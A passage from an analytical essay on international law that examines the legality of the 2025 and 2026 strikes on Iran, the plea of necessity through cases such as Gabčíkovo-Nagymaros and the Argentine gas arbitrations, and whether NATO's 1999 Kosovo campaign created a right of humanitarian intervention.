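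Most lawyers were unconvinced that the strikes on Iran were lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), the Dutch military lawyer Terry Gill saw no sign that Iran was preparing an attack, and noted that negotiations were still going on when the bombing began. Gill also argued that Osirak and al-Kibar had not created a right to use force to stop a hostile state from getting weapons of mass destruction ("forcible counterproliferation"), because a government's silence or expression of "understanding" does not show that it accepts a new rule. Gill did allow that governments sometimes tolerate an unlawful use of force, as they perhaps did with al-Kibar, when there is almost no chance of a settlement and the attacker does no more than the emergency requires. Gill found it hard to fit the Iran campaign into that category because it killed scientists and came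 with demands for unconditional surrender.

Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, none of them friends of Iran, condemned Israel's strikes as a breach of Iranian sovereignty, according to The Jewish Independent's *Strike first, argue later*. Their protests count for more than those of Iran's allies, because these three states had reasons to keep quiet. France and Germany cautiously affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

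The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was unusually clear about the American strikes, saying that they had no legal framework but that there was "a legitimacy" in neutralizing Iran's nuclear structures. Although he approved of the result, his statement is evidence that preventive strikes have not become lawful.

### Iran, February 2026

The second attack was much larger. Its opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and several top commanders. Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and neighbouring states that had taken no part in the attack.

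American officials gave several legal justifications for the attack. Just Security reports that Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, described 47 years of Iranian hostility and terrorism as a series of armed attacks. President Donald Trump said Iran had been about to attack first. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, suggested that Israel was going to strike anyway and that Iran would then have hit American forces, but he later retreated from this. The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack. Israel said it was still in the armed conflict of the previous June. The United States sent the Security Council the letter that Article 51 requires, but *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Finucane, 2026), by a former State Department lawyer, argues that the letter fails to identify a legal basis.

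The scholarly consensus against this attack was broader than in 2025 and included people who had been sympathetic the first time. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the laws of war, had thought that the June 2025 strikes might qualify as anticipatory self-defence, but saw no such justification for a new attack. The Just Security writers who had defended the earlier strikes as part of a continuing war found the new ones harder to justify, because of the ceasefire and because the June strikes had made the threat less pressing by setting back the nuclear programme.

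The main dissent is the post from Duke University, which argues that the United States and Iran were already at war. It has serious evidence. By Pentagon estimates, militias backed by Iran killed 603 American service members in Iraq, and such groups attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early 2024. The post adds that there had never been a "general conclusion of peace". But that phrase comes from a war crimes tribunal, which used it to decide how long the laws of war continue to protect people. It does not follow that either side may resume bombing at will until they sign a peace treaty.

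The post's other main argument concerns imminence. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it could have turned into weapons-grade material within days, and it expelled the inspectors afterwards. These facts show a real danger, but not that Iran had decided to attack anyone. Rubio, whom the post also quotes, said that in "about a year or a year and a half" Iran would have too many missiles and drones to stop. On that estimate, Washington still had many months to try something else.

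### Sorting the reactions of 2026

Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported the operation within hours. Other governments said more about the law, and the table gives the positions Just Security reports.

| Government or body | On legality | On the attack and its aims |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Rejected it, the first EU country to do so explicitly | Opposed the attack |
| Italy | Rejected it, after Spain | |
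| France | Criticized it | Blamed Iran for the wider escalation |
| Belgium (Foreign Minister Maxime Prévot) | The attack "does not comply with the norms" | "Justified for global security" |
| Germany (Chancellor Friedrich Merz) | Classifying the attack legally would have "relatively little effect" | Shared many of the aims |
| Netherlands (Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen) | International law "isn't the only framework" | Called for realism about a "murderous" regime |
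| Russia and China | Condemned the attack | Condemned the attack |
| African Union | Condemned the attack and Iran's retaliation | |

None of the European statements says that the law allows states to attack a hostile country's weapons programme before an attack is imminent. Prévot's statement comes closest to the "illegal but legitimate" defence and concedes the breach of international law. DW's *Did the US‑Israel strikes on Iran break international law?* (2026) reports that Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, also admitted to "doubts" about legality.

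Merz's answer is more troubling for anyone who cares about the ban on force. He proposed no new right, but he saw little use in applying the existing rule. If enough governments take that attitude, the rule may stop restraining anyone, even though nothing has replaced it and the Charter still legally binds every member to obey it.

The reactions are better evidence that some governments accepted the attack as justified, but even for that they are not fully reliable. Trump threatened Spain with sanctions over its legal position, so other allies knew they might be punished for speaking candidly. Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January and then fired on its neighbours, which gave other governments a reason not to defend it. Some of the governments that condemned the attack had failed to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The way to correct for these influences is to compare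 each government's reaction with what it said when a rival did the same thing.

The lack of a Security Council condemnation of the 2026 strikes on Iran proves nothing, because the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution against itself. After the Osirak strike in 1981, it had been willing to vote against Israel.

Officials can clearly criticize an attack without calling it illegal. In March the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the Charter's ban on force, but on 1 December he called the attack "a clear miscalculation", according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry objected that an unlawful war should not be "sanitized" in this way. The objection was reasonable, because a miscalculation is a mistake about consequences, and even a lawful war can be one.

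### Where the war stands

The war has not ended. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 under which Iran was, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium and Washington was to waive sanctions without permanently lifting them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But talks on a full settlement have stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that both sides still carry out strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. The United States is blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claims control of the Strait of Hormuz and says it is still attacking ships there.

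In November, Iran's foreign minister still wanted an agreement that would rule out another war, while Trump called Iran's terms unacceptable (Reuters, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026). On 1 December, Trump said the United States no longer needed a deal, and Iranian officials said they had specific plans to break the blockade.

### Whether the strikes worked

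Every argument for these strikes assumes that bombing a weapons programme delays it long enough to matter. Defenders cite Osirak most often, but the evidence that the strike there caused such a delay is mixed.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, drew on new Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Before the raid, Iraq was drifting towards a weapons option but had no dedicated weapons programme. French engineers and international inspectors would have made it difficult to take plutonium from the reactor unnoticed. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme based on enriching uranium. It was badly run, but ten years later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb.

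People often say the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion after it. These figures come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s. Hamza later made claims about Iraq's weapons that proved badly wrong, so it is safer to treat his figures as a rough sign that the programme grew a great deal.

Defenders reply that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb at a critical time. Enriching uranium was a slower and harder route, as Braut-Hegghammer accepts, and Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. According to Israel365 News' *No Nuclear Weapons in Syria?*, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, gave the Israeli air force commander of 1981 a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor in 1991, with a handwritten note of thanks. Defenders can also argue that the raid did not create Saddam's ambition.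 In captured Iraqi records, the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki found that Saddam had talked before the raid about using a nuclear deterrent as cover for a conventional war against Israel.

Both accounts can be true. The central question is how quickly Iraq could have used Osirak to make a bomb while inspectors were watching, and nobody can know that. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed finally stopped the secret programme, but the Israelis who planned the raid could not have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait.

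Al-Kibar looks more like a success. Syria never finished a replacement, and the Islamic State later controlled the area and might have captured the reactor if it had been left intact. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and collapsed into civil war less than four years after the strike. A country with its own nuclear scientists and money can start again, as Iraq did.

The results in Iran are much harder to judge. After the June 2025 strikes, Trump said the nuclear facilities had been "obliterated". Eight months later, the American envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was "probably a week away" from having industrial-grade material for a bomb. If both men were right, the strikes set Iran back by well under a year. Otherwise, the public heard a false account of the danger, either when the bombing ended or when it was about to start again.

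The strikes also left outsiders much less able to monitor Iran's nuclear program. After Iran expelled the inspectors, the head of the IAEA could no longer say for certain where the enriched uranium was. In November 2026 Iran still refused to send it abroad, and officials disagreed about how badly the bombing had damaged the nuclear sites, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). The agency was still asking to visit a key site, as CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. Until it gets in, nobody outside Iran can tell how long the two bombing campaigns have delayed the program.

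## Testing a plea of necessity

A government that cannot show self-defence can still plead necessity. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility sets the conditions. The articles are not a treaty. The International Law Commission adopted them in 2001 as a statement of the general law on breaches by states, and courts mostly treat them as law. To discourage abuse, the Commission worded Article 25 as a prohibition. A state may not plead necessity unless all of the following are true:

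- The act protects an essential interest.
- That interest faces a grave and imminent peril.
- The act is the only way to protect it.
- The act does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states that the broken rule protects, or of the international community as a whole.
- The broken rule does not itself exclude the plea.
- The state did not contribute to the situation.

Article 26 bars the plea when the state has breached a peremptory norm, and Article 27 deals with what the state owes afterwards.

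A successful plea of necessity achieves less than governments tend to suggest. When Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam project, the International Court of Justice pointed out in 1997 that a good plea would only free Hungary from responsibility for breaching its treaty. It would not mean that Hungary had complied with the treaty, or that the treaty had stopped binding it.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

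In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British territorial waters, and its oil began to threaten the coast. After other remedies had failed, the British government had the wreck bombed to burn off the remaining oil. The International Law Commission (2007) cites the episode in its commentary on Article 25. The case for necessity was strong because the coastline was an essential interest, the oil was already leaking, and Liberia stood to lose only the wreck.

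No state protested, and governments later agreed a convention for such cases. But Britain never gave a legal justification, saying only that the danger was extreme and that it had tried everything else. That makes other states' silence hard to interpret, as it was after the al-Kibar raid. Robert Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), complains that in the environmental precedents an official's use of the word "necessity" is often treated as a legal claim. The *Torrey Canyon* case is a good model of what the plea requires, but it is weak evidence that states had accepted the plea as law.

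### Hungary's dams, condition by condition

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the work and then abandoned part of it. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", saying the project would ruin wetlands and endanger Budapest's drinking water. Both sides accepted that an earlier draft of Article 25 stated the right test.

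Hungary easily established an essential interest. The judges accepted that protecting the natural environment counted as one, even though the country's existence did not depend on it.

Hungary's main difficulty was proving the peril. The Court held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril' could not suffice", and Hungary's own scientists had supplied little more than that. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects, and asked for at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. The dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros depended on how the two countries would run the power plant, which they had not settled.

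The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent once a state establishes that it is "certain and inevitable". This test is more generous than Webster's about timing, but much stricter about probability. The Commission's commentary relaxes the probability requirement slightly by allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. It is still unclear how a court should treat a catastrophe that everyone agrees is possible but unlikely. A small probability of enormous harm may be a good reason for precautions, but nothing in the judgment indicates that it would satisfy Article 25.

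The peril must also be grave. In 1912 a tribunal considered the Ottoman Empire's excuse that a financial crisis had delayed its payments to Russia. It accepted that a state need not destroy itself to honour an obligation, but called it a "manifest exaggeration" to say that paying six million francs would have endangered the empire.

Hungary also had other ways to protect Budapest's water. It could have discharged gravel into the river below the dam to stop the bed from sinking, or purified the river water. The Court held that the higher cost of purification made no difference. The Commission also counts cooperation with other states and action through international organizations as alternatives. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's barrier in the West Bank, the Court acknowledged deadly attacks on Israeli civilians but was not convinced that building along the chosen route was the only way to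 protect them.

The judges never had to decide whether Hungary had seriously harmed an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. Germany's invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 most clearly fails this condition, and the Commission calls it perhaps the classic abuse of necessity. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg told parliament that "necessity knows no law" and promised to make good the wrong to Belgium. But Germany was sacrificing Belgium's independence to protect its own security, and under Article 25 a state cannot decide by itself that its interest outweighs another state's.

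Some rules exclude the plea because they were written for emergencies. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, says those laws exclude the plea unless a particular rule provides otherwise. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied similar reasoning to individuals in 1948, when it tried managers of the Krupp steel firm for plunder and forced labour. The tribunal rejected the argument that a belligerent may set the rules aside whenever its situation becomes critical.

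Finally, Hungary had helped to cause its own predicament. It had signed the treaty after many technical studies, and in February 1989 it had agreed to speed up the work, but it suspended the work three months later. The Court said that Hungary's contribution would have defeated the plea even if all the other conditions had been met. Under the Commission's commentary, a state's contribution must be "sufficiently substantial" to rule out the plea, since otherwise hardly any government could rely on it.

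### Argentina: one crisis, two answers

Tribunals can apply these conditions to the same crisis and reach opposite results. At the end of 2001 Argentina's economy collapsed. The government froze bank deposits and defaulted on its debts, and the country went through several presidents in two weeks amid deadly riots. In January 2002 the government converted gas tariffs from dollars into pesos, although it had promised investors that it would calculate them in dollars. The peso soon lost most of its value.

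CMS and LG&E, two American companies with stakes in the gas industry, brought claims against Argentina under the same investment treaty. The CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity in 2005 and awarded the company about $133 million. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal accepted the plea and excused Argentina from liability for a period of almost seventeen months. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals.

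| Question | CMS | LG&E |
|---|---|---|
| How grave was the crisis? | Severe, but short of total collapse | It threatened the collapse of the state |
| Was there another way? | Yes, economists had suggested several | No, the country needed a general recovery plan that dealt with tariffs |
| Had Argentina contributed? | Yes, through years of government policy | The investors had not proved it |
| Who bears the losses from the emergency? | Argentina, even if its plea had succeeded | The investors |

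The disagreement about the "only way" comes from how precisely each tribunal described Argentina's act. The CMS tribunal asked whether Argentina could have chosen a different policy, which is nearly always possible in economics. The LG&E tribunal asked whether it had to do something of this general kind, which leaves a government free to pick the breach that suits it. Neither reading is satisfactory. In 2010 a review committee annulled another award against Argentina, in the Enron case, partly because the arbitrators had not explained what "only way" meant, such as whether an alternative counts if it would work much less well.

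The LG&E decision is also a weaker precedent for the plea than it looks, because the tribunal relied first on a treaty clause that allowed measures necessary for a country's essential security, and used Article 25 only as support. A committee that reviewed the CMS award in 2007 explained that if such a clause applies, the state has not breached the treaty, whereas the plea matters only after a breach. It criticized the CMS tribunal for confusing the clause with the plea, but had no power to annul the award for that mistake.

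The two tribunals could disagree about losses because Article 27 leaves open whether a state that pleads necessity owes compensation. The Commission's commentary says that the possibility of compensation is, in certain cases, a proper condition for relying on the plea, because a state could otherwise make an innocent country pay for its emergency. Hungary accepted from the start that it would owe Czechoslovakia compensation. Article 27 is firmer about when the plea ends. The state must obey the rule again once the peril has passed, and if the peril recedes gradually, it must resume whatever part of its duty it can perform.

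### The Northern Ireland Protocol Bill

Britain made one of the weaker recent pleas in 2022, over part of its Brexit agreement with the European Union. The Northern Ireland Protocol kept Northern Ireland under many EU rules on goods, so goods arriving from the rest of the United Kingdom faced checks. In June the government introduced a bill to override much of the Protocol. Ministers accepted that this meant not performing their obligations (Cormacain 2022, *Northern Ireland Protocol Bill*), but said that necessity justified it.

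The UK government's *Northern Ireland Protocol Bill* (2022), a statement of its legal position, identified political stability and the Good Friday peace agreement as essential interests. That was reasonable, since the dispute was preventing the formation of a government in Belfast. But when the statement summarized Article 25, it left out the words "grave and imminent peril". The rest of the case was no stronger:

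- **Only way.** The protocol had its own emergency clause, Article 16, which allowed limited safeguard measures. Ministers had said in 2021 that the conditions for using it were met. They also said that they still preferred a negotiated solution.
- **No contribution.** Britain had negotiated and signed the protocol less than three years earlier. The statement replied that the peril "was not inherent in the Protocol's provisions".
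- **Temporary breach.** The government expected the situation to last into the "medium to long term".

Ireland's government told parliament that the British approach was "wholly inconsistent with international law" (Oireachtas, 2022). According to the Institute for Government's *The Northern Ireland Protocol Bill*, the legal statement contained no evidence and most legal commentators were unpersuaded.

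Britain and the EU reached a new agreement, the Windsor Framework, in February 2023. The UK government (2023) then restored the missing words about a grave and imminent peril, and conceded that the bill was no longer the "only way" and had no legal justification. The bill never became law. A deal reached within nine months suggests that breaking the protocol had never been the only way, although one could say that the plea ended when Article 27 required it to. Ministers might reply that the EU compromised only because of the bill, but Article 25 does not excuse a breach merely because it improves a state's bargaining position.

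### Whether states should have this plea at all

Sloane doubts that Article 25 was existing law when the Commission wrote it. In 1997 the Court called the plea customary law, citing only the Commission's draft. The Commission then cited the Court in support of its final text. In 2004 the Court applied that text, again without examining what states did or believed.

The older precedents were also narrower. In 1829 Mexico detained a British ship to keep news from reaching a Spanish squadron, and in 1832 Portugal seized British property to feed troops fighting an insurgency. The British government's legal adviser defended both acts under the old right of self-preservation, which did not require weighing Mexico's gain against the shipowner's loss. According to Sloane, no tribunal upheld necessity for any purpose other than self-preservation before the Argentine cases.

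Article 25 instead asks whether the breach was the lesser evil. National legal systems often allow that defence, but they have courts to check the claim and legislatures to correct the courts. Sloane worries that international law has no reliable equivalent. Sloane also warns that a state may get "two bites at the apple" if it can fall back on Article 25 when a treaty's own emergency clause doesn't help, a description that largely fits Britain's bill.

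Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, gives the fullest reply. Manton calls the plea a safety valve that keeps obligations binding without requiring compliance however severe the consequences, and argues that international law "must sometimes bend so that it does not break". On this view, customary law already supports the plea and limits it tightly, and the fear of abuse is unfounded. A government facing ruin will probably break its treaty anyway, and it does less damage if it can argue for a narrow excuse than if it has to reject the law altogether.

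The record supports Manton up to a point. Hungary lost, most of the tribunals in the Argentine cases rejected the plea, and Britain gave up its claim. Sloane's criticism of the Court's reasoning is sound, but several governments have since endorsed Article 25, so the plea is more plausibly customary law now than it was in 2001. Manton is less convincing about abuse, because Hungary and Argentina had to answer to judges or arbitrators and Britain was facing litigation. The Court says the state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions, but if no court has jurisdiction, the only other judges are governments with their own interests.

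### Cyber attacks by an unknown author

Much of the recent support for the plea comes from governments worried about cyber attacks. Suppose malicious software is shutting down hospitals in Arvia, and engineers trace its commands to a server in another country, Corland. They cannot tell whether the attacker is a hostile government or a criminal gang. Arvia could stop the attack by breaking into and disabling the server, but that would probably violate Corland's sovereignty.

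Arvia's other defences are doubtful. States disagree about whether a cyber attack without physical damage can be an armed attack that permits self-defence. Countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer obey the law, are available only against a state that has committed a breach. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) argue in *The Plea of Necessity* that necessity can apply where these defences do not, because it depends on the danger and does not require the state to identify the attacker. It can even excuse infringing the rights of a country that did nothing wrong.

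*Plea of necessity*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, collects national positions on the plea. Germany and the Netherlands say there that a state may plead necessity before it knows where an attack came from. Norway would allow an operation against infrastructure in a third country under some conditions, even if it violated that country's sovereignty.

Uncertainty about who attacked is separate from uncertainty about whether a peril exists. The Netherlands says the damage must be "imminent and objectively verifiable", and the Czech Republic says the evidence must clearly establish the peril. Neither requires the damage to be physical. Germany and the Czech Republic would also let a state act before it knows the full extent of the harm. Arvia passes this test if its hospitals are failing. If its engineers have found only dormant software that might be for spying,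 Arvia has an apprehension of danger, as Hungary did, and fails the test.

Arvia must then show that it could not disconnect the hospitals or ask Corland to shut the server down. If the same server runs Corland's ambulance service, the plea probably fails, because Arvia would be protecting its own patients at the expense of Corland's. If the malware had escaped from Arvia's own intelligence service, Arvia would have contributed to the peril.

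Under Germany's more flexible test, the more important an interest is to a state's basic functioning, the less grave the peril needs to be. This is risky because governments tend to think their own interests are important. Germany itself warns against assuming too readily that an interest is essential, and Arimatsu and Schmitt add that a government cannot make infrastructure essential merely by labelling it critical. They suggest asking what the country depends on. A major port may be essential to a country that imports its food by sea, but not to one that brings it in by road.

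### Why necessity does not excuse a war

France says any measures it took out of necessity against a cyber attack would remain peaceful. This fits the prevailing view that necessity cannot excuse one state's use of force against another. The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, so Article 26 rules out the plea for any use of force serious enough to be aggression.

Another objection covers smaller attacks. The Commission says in its commentary that Article 25 is not meant for conduct that other rules already regulate, and that the use of force is a particularly important example. The UN Charter provides for emergencies through self-defence and Security Council authorization. If a government that failed the test for self-defence could try again under Article 25, the limits in Article 51 would achieve little. The Commission says the *Caroline* affair really involved necessity, but adds that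 the law on force was quite different at the time.

The commentary deliberately takes no position on whether humanitarian intervention can be lawful without Security Council authorization. It treats the question as outside Article 25 and leaves it to the rules on the use of force. Anyone who cites Article 25 to defend a humanitarian war is therefore using it for a purpose its drafters disclaimed.

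Belgium had made this argument two years before the Commission finished its work. After Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members over the 1999 bombing, Belgium told the International Court of Justice that the campaign was a lawful humanitarian intervention and that, if the judges disagreed, necessity excused it. Belgium argued that NATO had acted to protect people in Kosovo from a grave and imminent peril, and that the values at stake, such as the right to life and the ban on torture, ranked higher than any rule NATO might have broken. The Court found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the plea.

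Belgium's argument has obvious moral force but fits the law badly. The draft article of the time referred to an essential interest "of the State", and the people in danger were not Belgians. The final text removed that obstacle, since the commentary allows a state to act for the international community as a whole, but it left the ban on aggression in place. Belgium could argue that peremptory norms also favoured its action, but the Commission denies that one breach of such a norm can excuse another. For example, it says that genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide.

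A minority of lawyers would still allow the plea for minor uses of force. Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer who prepared the Commission's early draft, suggested that some brief incursions with limited aims fall short of aggression and might breach only an ordinary rule. For example, soldiers might cross the border for a few hours to put out a fire at a chemical depot in a neighbouring region whose government has collapsed. It would be odd to call that aggression, and the *Torrey Canyon* case suggests that other states would not object.

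Ago's view is possible because nobody has settled whether every unlawful use of force breaches a peremptory norm. The best argument against it is that a government can describe almost any raid as brief and limited. Britain's minesweeping in the Corfu Channel was both, and the Court still found that it violated Albania's sovereignty. If the exception exists, it fits the burning depot much better than a strike on a weapons programme, which would harm the target state's security and usually kill people. It could not cover NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo. If that campaign was lawful, the justification must come from the law on the use of force itself.

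## Deciding whether Kosovo created an exception to the ban on force

The rules on force allowed the Kosovo war only if they included an exception for humanitarian intervention, the use of force in another state without its consent to protect people there from mass atrocities. The UN Charter has no such exception. Some lawyers think customary law included one by 1999, and others thought the war might begin to create one. Both claims depend on what NATO governments said about the law at the time and how other states responded.

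### The war

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with about two million inhabitants, roughly 80 percent of them ethnic Albanians. Serbia and Montenegro were all that remained of Yugoslavia, which Slobodan Milosevic led. The government in Belgrade took away most of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. By 1998 a separatist group, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), was attacking Serbian police and officials. The police and army responded with a campaign that did heavy harm to Albanian civilians. By September about 230,000 people had fled their homes.

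The Security Council passed three resolutions on Kosovo that year under Chapter VII of the Charter. It imposed an arms embargo, demanded a ceasefire and warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe", but it did not authorize force. In October, with NATO threatening air strikes, Milosevic agreed to withdraw forces and admit international monitors. The truce soon failed. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos report in *The Kosovo Crisis* that the KLA stepped up its attacks as the Yugoslav troops left, and that the troops then returned with tanks and heavy artillery. On 15 January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak.

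In February the United States, Russia and four European powers convened peace talks at Rambouillet, near Paris. The Yugoslav delegation reported "major progress" on self-government for Kosovo but refused to sign the final text. NATO did not ask the Security Council to authorize force, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. China had just vetoed the renewal of a successful UN mission in neighbouring Macedonia because of Macedonia's links with Taiwan. Greenwood (2002), in *Humanitarian intervention*, cites that veto as a sign of how little chance NATO had of getting authorization.

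The bombing began on 24 March. Several NATO governments had expected it to last a few days, but it lasted 78. After four weeks of limited success, NATO extended it to industrial targets across Serbia. Human Rights Watch later estimated that the bombs had killed about 500 civilians. During the same weeks, Yugoslav forces killed thousands of Kosovo Albanians and drove more than 800,000 out of the province. In June, Milosevic accepted a peace plan and withdrew his forces.

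Two days into the campaign, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn it as a "flagrant violation" of the Charter. Only China and Namibia voted with Russia, and the other twelve members voted against.

### What NATO governments said about the law

NATO never published a full legal argument. Its Secretary General, Lord Robertson, wrote in 2000 that the members had considered several factors, including Yugoslavia's defiance of the Security Council and the small chance of another resolution, and had agreed that "a sufficient legal basis" existed. He did not explain how these factors created a right to use force. His predecessor, Javier Solana, had spoken of "a moral duty" just before the bombing began.

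Britain made the clearest claim. In October 1998 the Foreign Office told its allies that states could use force without Council authorization on grounds of "overwhelming humanitarian necessity". It set three conditions: convincing and generally accepted evidence of extreme distress on a large scale, no practicable alternative, and no more force than the aim required. But a month later a Foreign Office minister, Baroness Symons, described something narrower than a general right to stop atrocities. She told parliament that there was "no general doctrine of humanitarian necessity in international law", and that limited force was justifiable only in exceptional cases, in support of purposes that the Council had already laid down.

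Belgium pleaded necessity and also argued for a right of humanitarian intervention. The Netherlands came close to arguing for that right, but no other NATO member clearly relied on it.

France relied on the Security Council's 1998 resolutions and said that NATO's action drew its legitimacy from the Council's authority. This argument is weak. The Council normally authorizes force by permitting "all necessary means", but it had not used those words about Kosovo. It had said only that it would consider "additional measures" if the parties made no progress. Russia and China had explained that they let the later resolutions pass because these did not permit force, and no other member had contradicted them. Even Greenwood, who thinks the war was lawful, does not believe the Council had authorized it.

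The United States told the International Court of Justice that "a number of factors" justified the bombing. The United States was deliberately vague, according to Michael Matheson, a former legal adviser at the State Department. Many NATO members, including the United States, had never accepted humanitarian intervention as a legal basis for war. They wanted to justify the bombing without creating a doctrine that might "later haunt the Alliance if misused by others".

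Italy and Greece showed their unease more openly. Italy's foreign minister, Lamberto Dini, told parliament during the bombing that the allies had no agreed legal basis for such missions. Greece took no part and repeatedly asked for the strikes to stop, but never used its power to block them.

### Why the disclaimers matter

Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told the Bundestag in October 1998 that the threat of force was justified but that NATO's decision "must not become a precedent". France and Belgium also insisted that Kosovo was exceptional.

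These statements count heavily against a new customary rule, because a government that says "only this once" is not claiming a right that others may come to share.

A government can deny that Kosovo set a precedent without admitting that NATO acted illegally. Kinkel, for example, thought the law supported NATO in the special circumstances of Kosovo. But a justification that fits only one war can't establish a general practice that states accept as law.

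Vaughan Lowe, a British international lawyer, objected that such disclaimers would not restrain other governments. If NATO could call its war unique, they would call theirs unique too, perhaps with a much worse moral case. Lowe was right about the politics, as Russia later cited Kosovo to defend its seizure of Crimea. But NATO's example does not give other governments a legal right to do the same.

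### Whether the right already existed

The lawyers who disagreed most sharply about Kosovo had also taken sides in court. Greenwood represented Britain when Yugoslavia sued the NATO states, and Ian Brownlie represented Yugoslavia. Neither was a neutral observer, though both later said they were giving their own views.

Greenwood argues that a right of humanitarian intervention existed before the bombing of Yugoslavia began. The Charter protects human rights as well as sovereignty, and Greenwood thinks state practice since 1945 had gradually shifted the balance towards human rights. The main evidence comes from two interventions in the 1990s.

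In August 1990 ECOWAS, a group of West African states, sent troops into Liberia's civil war to stop what it called "the senseless killing" of civilians. It is unclear whether Liberia's president, Samuel Doe, had consented, and rebels killed him within weeks. The UN Security Council did not authorize the intervention beforehand but later praised it.

The second case is Iraq, where government forces crushed uprisings by Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south after the 1991 Gulf War. Hundreds of thousands of people fled. The Security Council condemned the repression but did not authorize force. The United States, Britain and others sent troops to protect Kurdish refugees, and in 1992 they banned Iraqi military flights over the south. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, said that "international law recognizes extreme humanitarian need".

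Hurd's statement is the sort of evidence Greenwood needs, because in it a government defended its conduct by claiming a legal right. But such statements were rare. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos find that no other state claimed a right of humanitarian intervention in any of the cases that supporters usually cite. As Greenwood accepts, India relied mainly on self-defence when it intervened in East Pakistan in 1971, as did Vietnam in Cambodia in 1978 and Tanzania in Uganda in 1979.

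Greenwood answers that the states that intervened in Iraq were "in practice asserting" the right, whatever they said. This is the weakest step in the argument. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice refused to attribute to the United States a legal claim that its government had not made. If lawyers could infer such a claim from a state's conduct, every breach would count as a proposal to change the law.

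Brownlie also surveyed legal scholarship from before Kosovo and found that only a minority of scholars accepted a right of humanitarian intervention. The survey is weaker evidence than the record of what states claimed, because scholars do not make customary law. But it makes it harder to believe that the right was already well established when NATO intervened.

The vote of 26 March 1999 seems to help Greenwood more, because seven of the twelve states that refused to condemn NATO were not members: Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia. If these seven thought the bombing was lawful, NATO had support on several continents.

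Most of what is known about why states voted against the Russian draft resolution suggests that they were not endorsing the bombing as lawful. Argentina and Gabon had spoken against the attacks two days before the vote, according to Franchini and Tzanakopoulos. Argentina and Brazil belonged to the Rio Group of Latin American states, which on 25 March had regretted a use of force that it said contravened the Charter. Malaysia and Slovenia complained that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's own violations. A state could vote against the draft because it did not want to help Milosevic and still think that NATO had broken the law. The draft would have failed anyway, since three of the states doing the bombing had a veto.

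### The best reasons for recognizing a right

Greenwood's moral argument is stronger than the evidence from practice. A law that forbids intervention whenever a permanent member of the Security Council objects would have forbidden other states to stop the Holocaust if one such member had refused to help. Greenwood thinks such a rule would contradict the principles underlying modern international law, and calls it "a counsel of despair" to say the rule is right and then praise those who break it.

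This is a good reason to want a different law, but it does not show that states have made one. Greenwood sometimes moves too quickly from arguing that the law should change to concluding that it has. The judges in the Corfu Channel case had already refused to let the failings of international institutions justify acting alone.

Critics say that powerful states would abuse a right of humanitarian intervention. Greenwood replies that states also abuse the right of self-defence, yet nobody proposes to abolish it. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the risk of abuse settles the matter, but outsiders can check a claim of self-defence more easily. Self-defence normally follows an attack on the state that claims it, whereas a state that wants to intervene for humanitarian reasons can choose among many cruel governments and may well choose an enemy. Christine Chinkin, another British scholar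 who thought the war unlawful, wrote in 1999 that it showed Western states still writing international law for everyone while ignoring its safeguards.

It is also unclear who should decide whether the conditions are met. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos argue that the ban on force loses most of its effect if each state decides for itself. If the Security Council decides instead, a permanent member could veto the finding that the conditions are met.

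### Whether Kosovo would have qualified

Greenwood thinks the law allows humanitarian intervention, but only when an emergency is causing or about to cause large-scale loss of life, military action is the only practicable way to stop it, and the Security Council cannot act. The force must also be proportionate. He thinks Kosovo met all these conditions.

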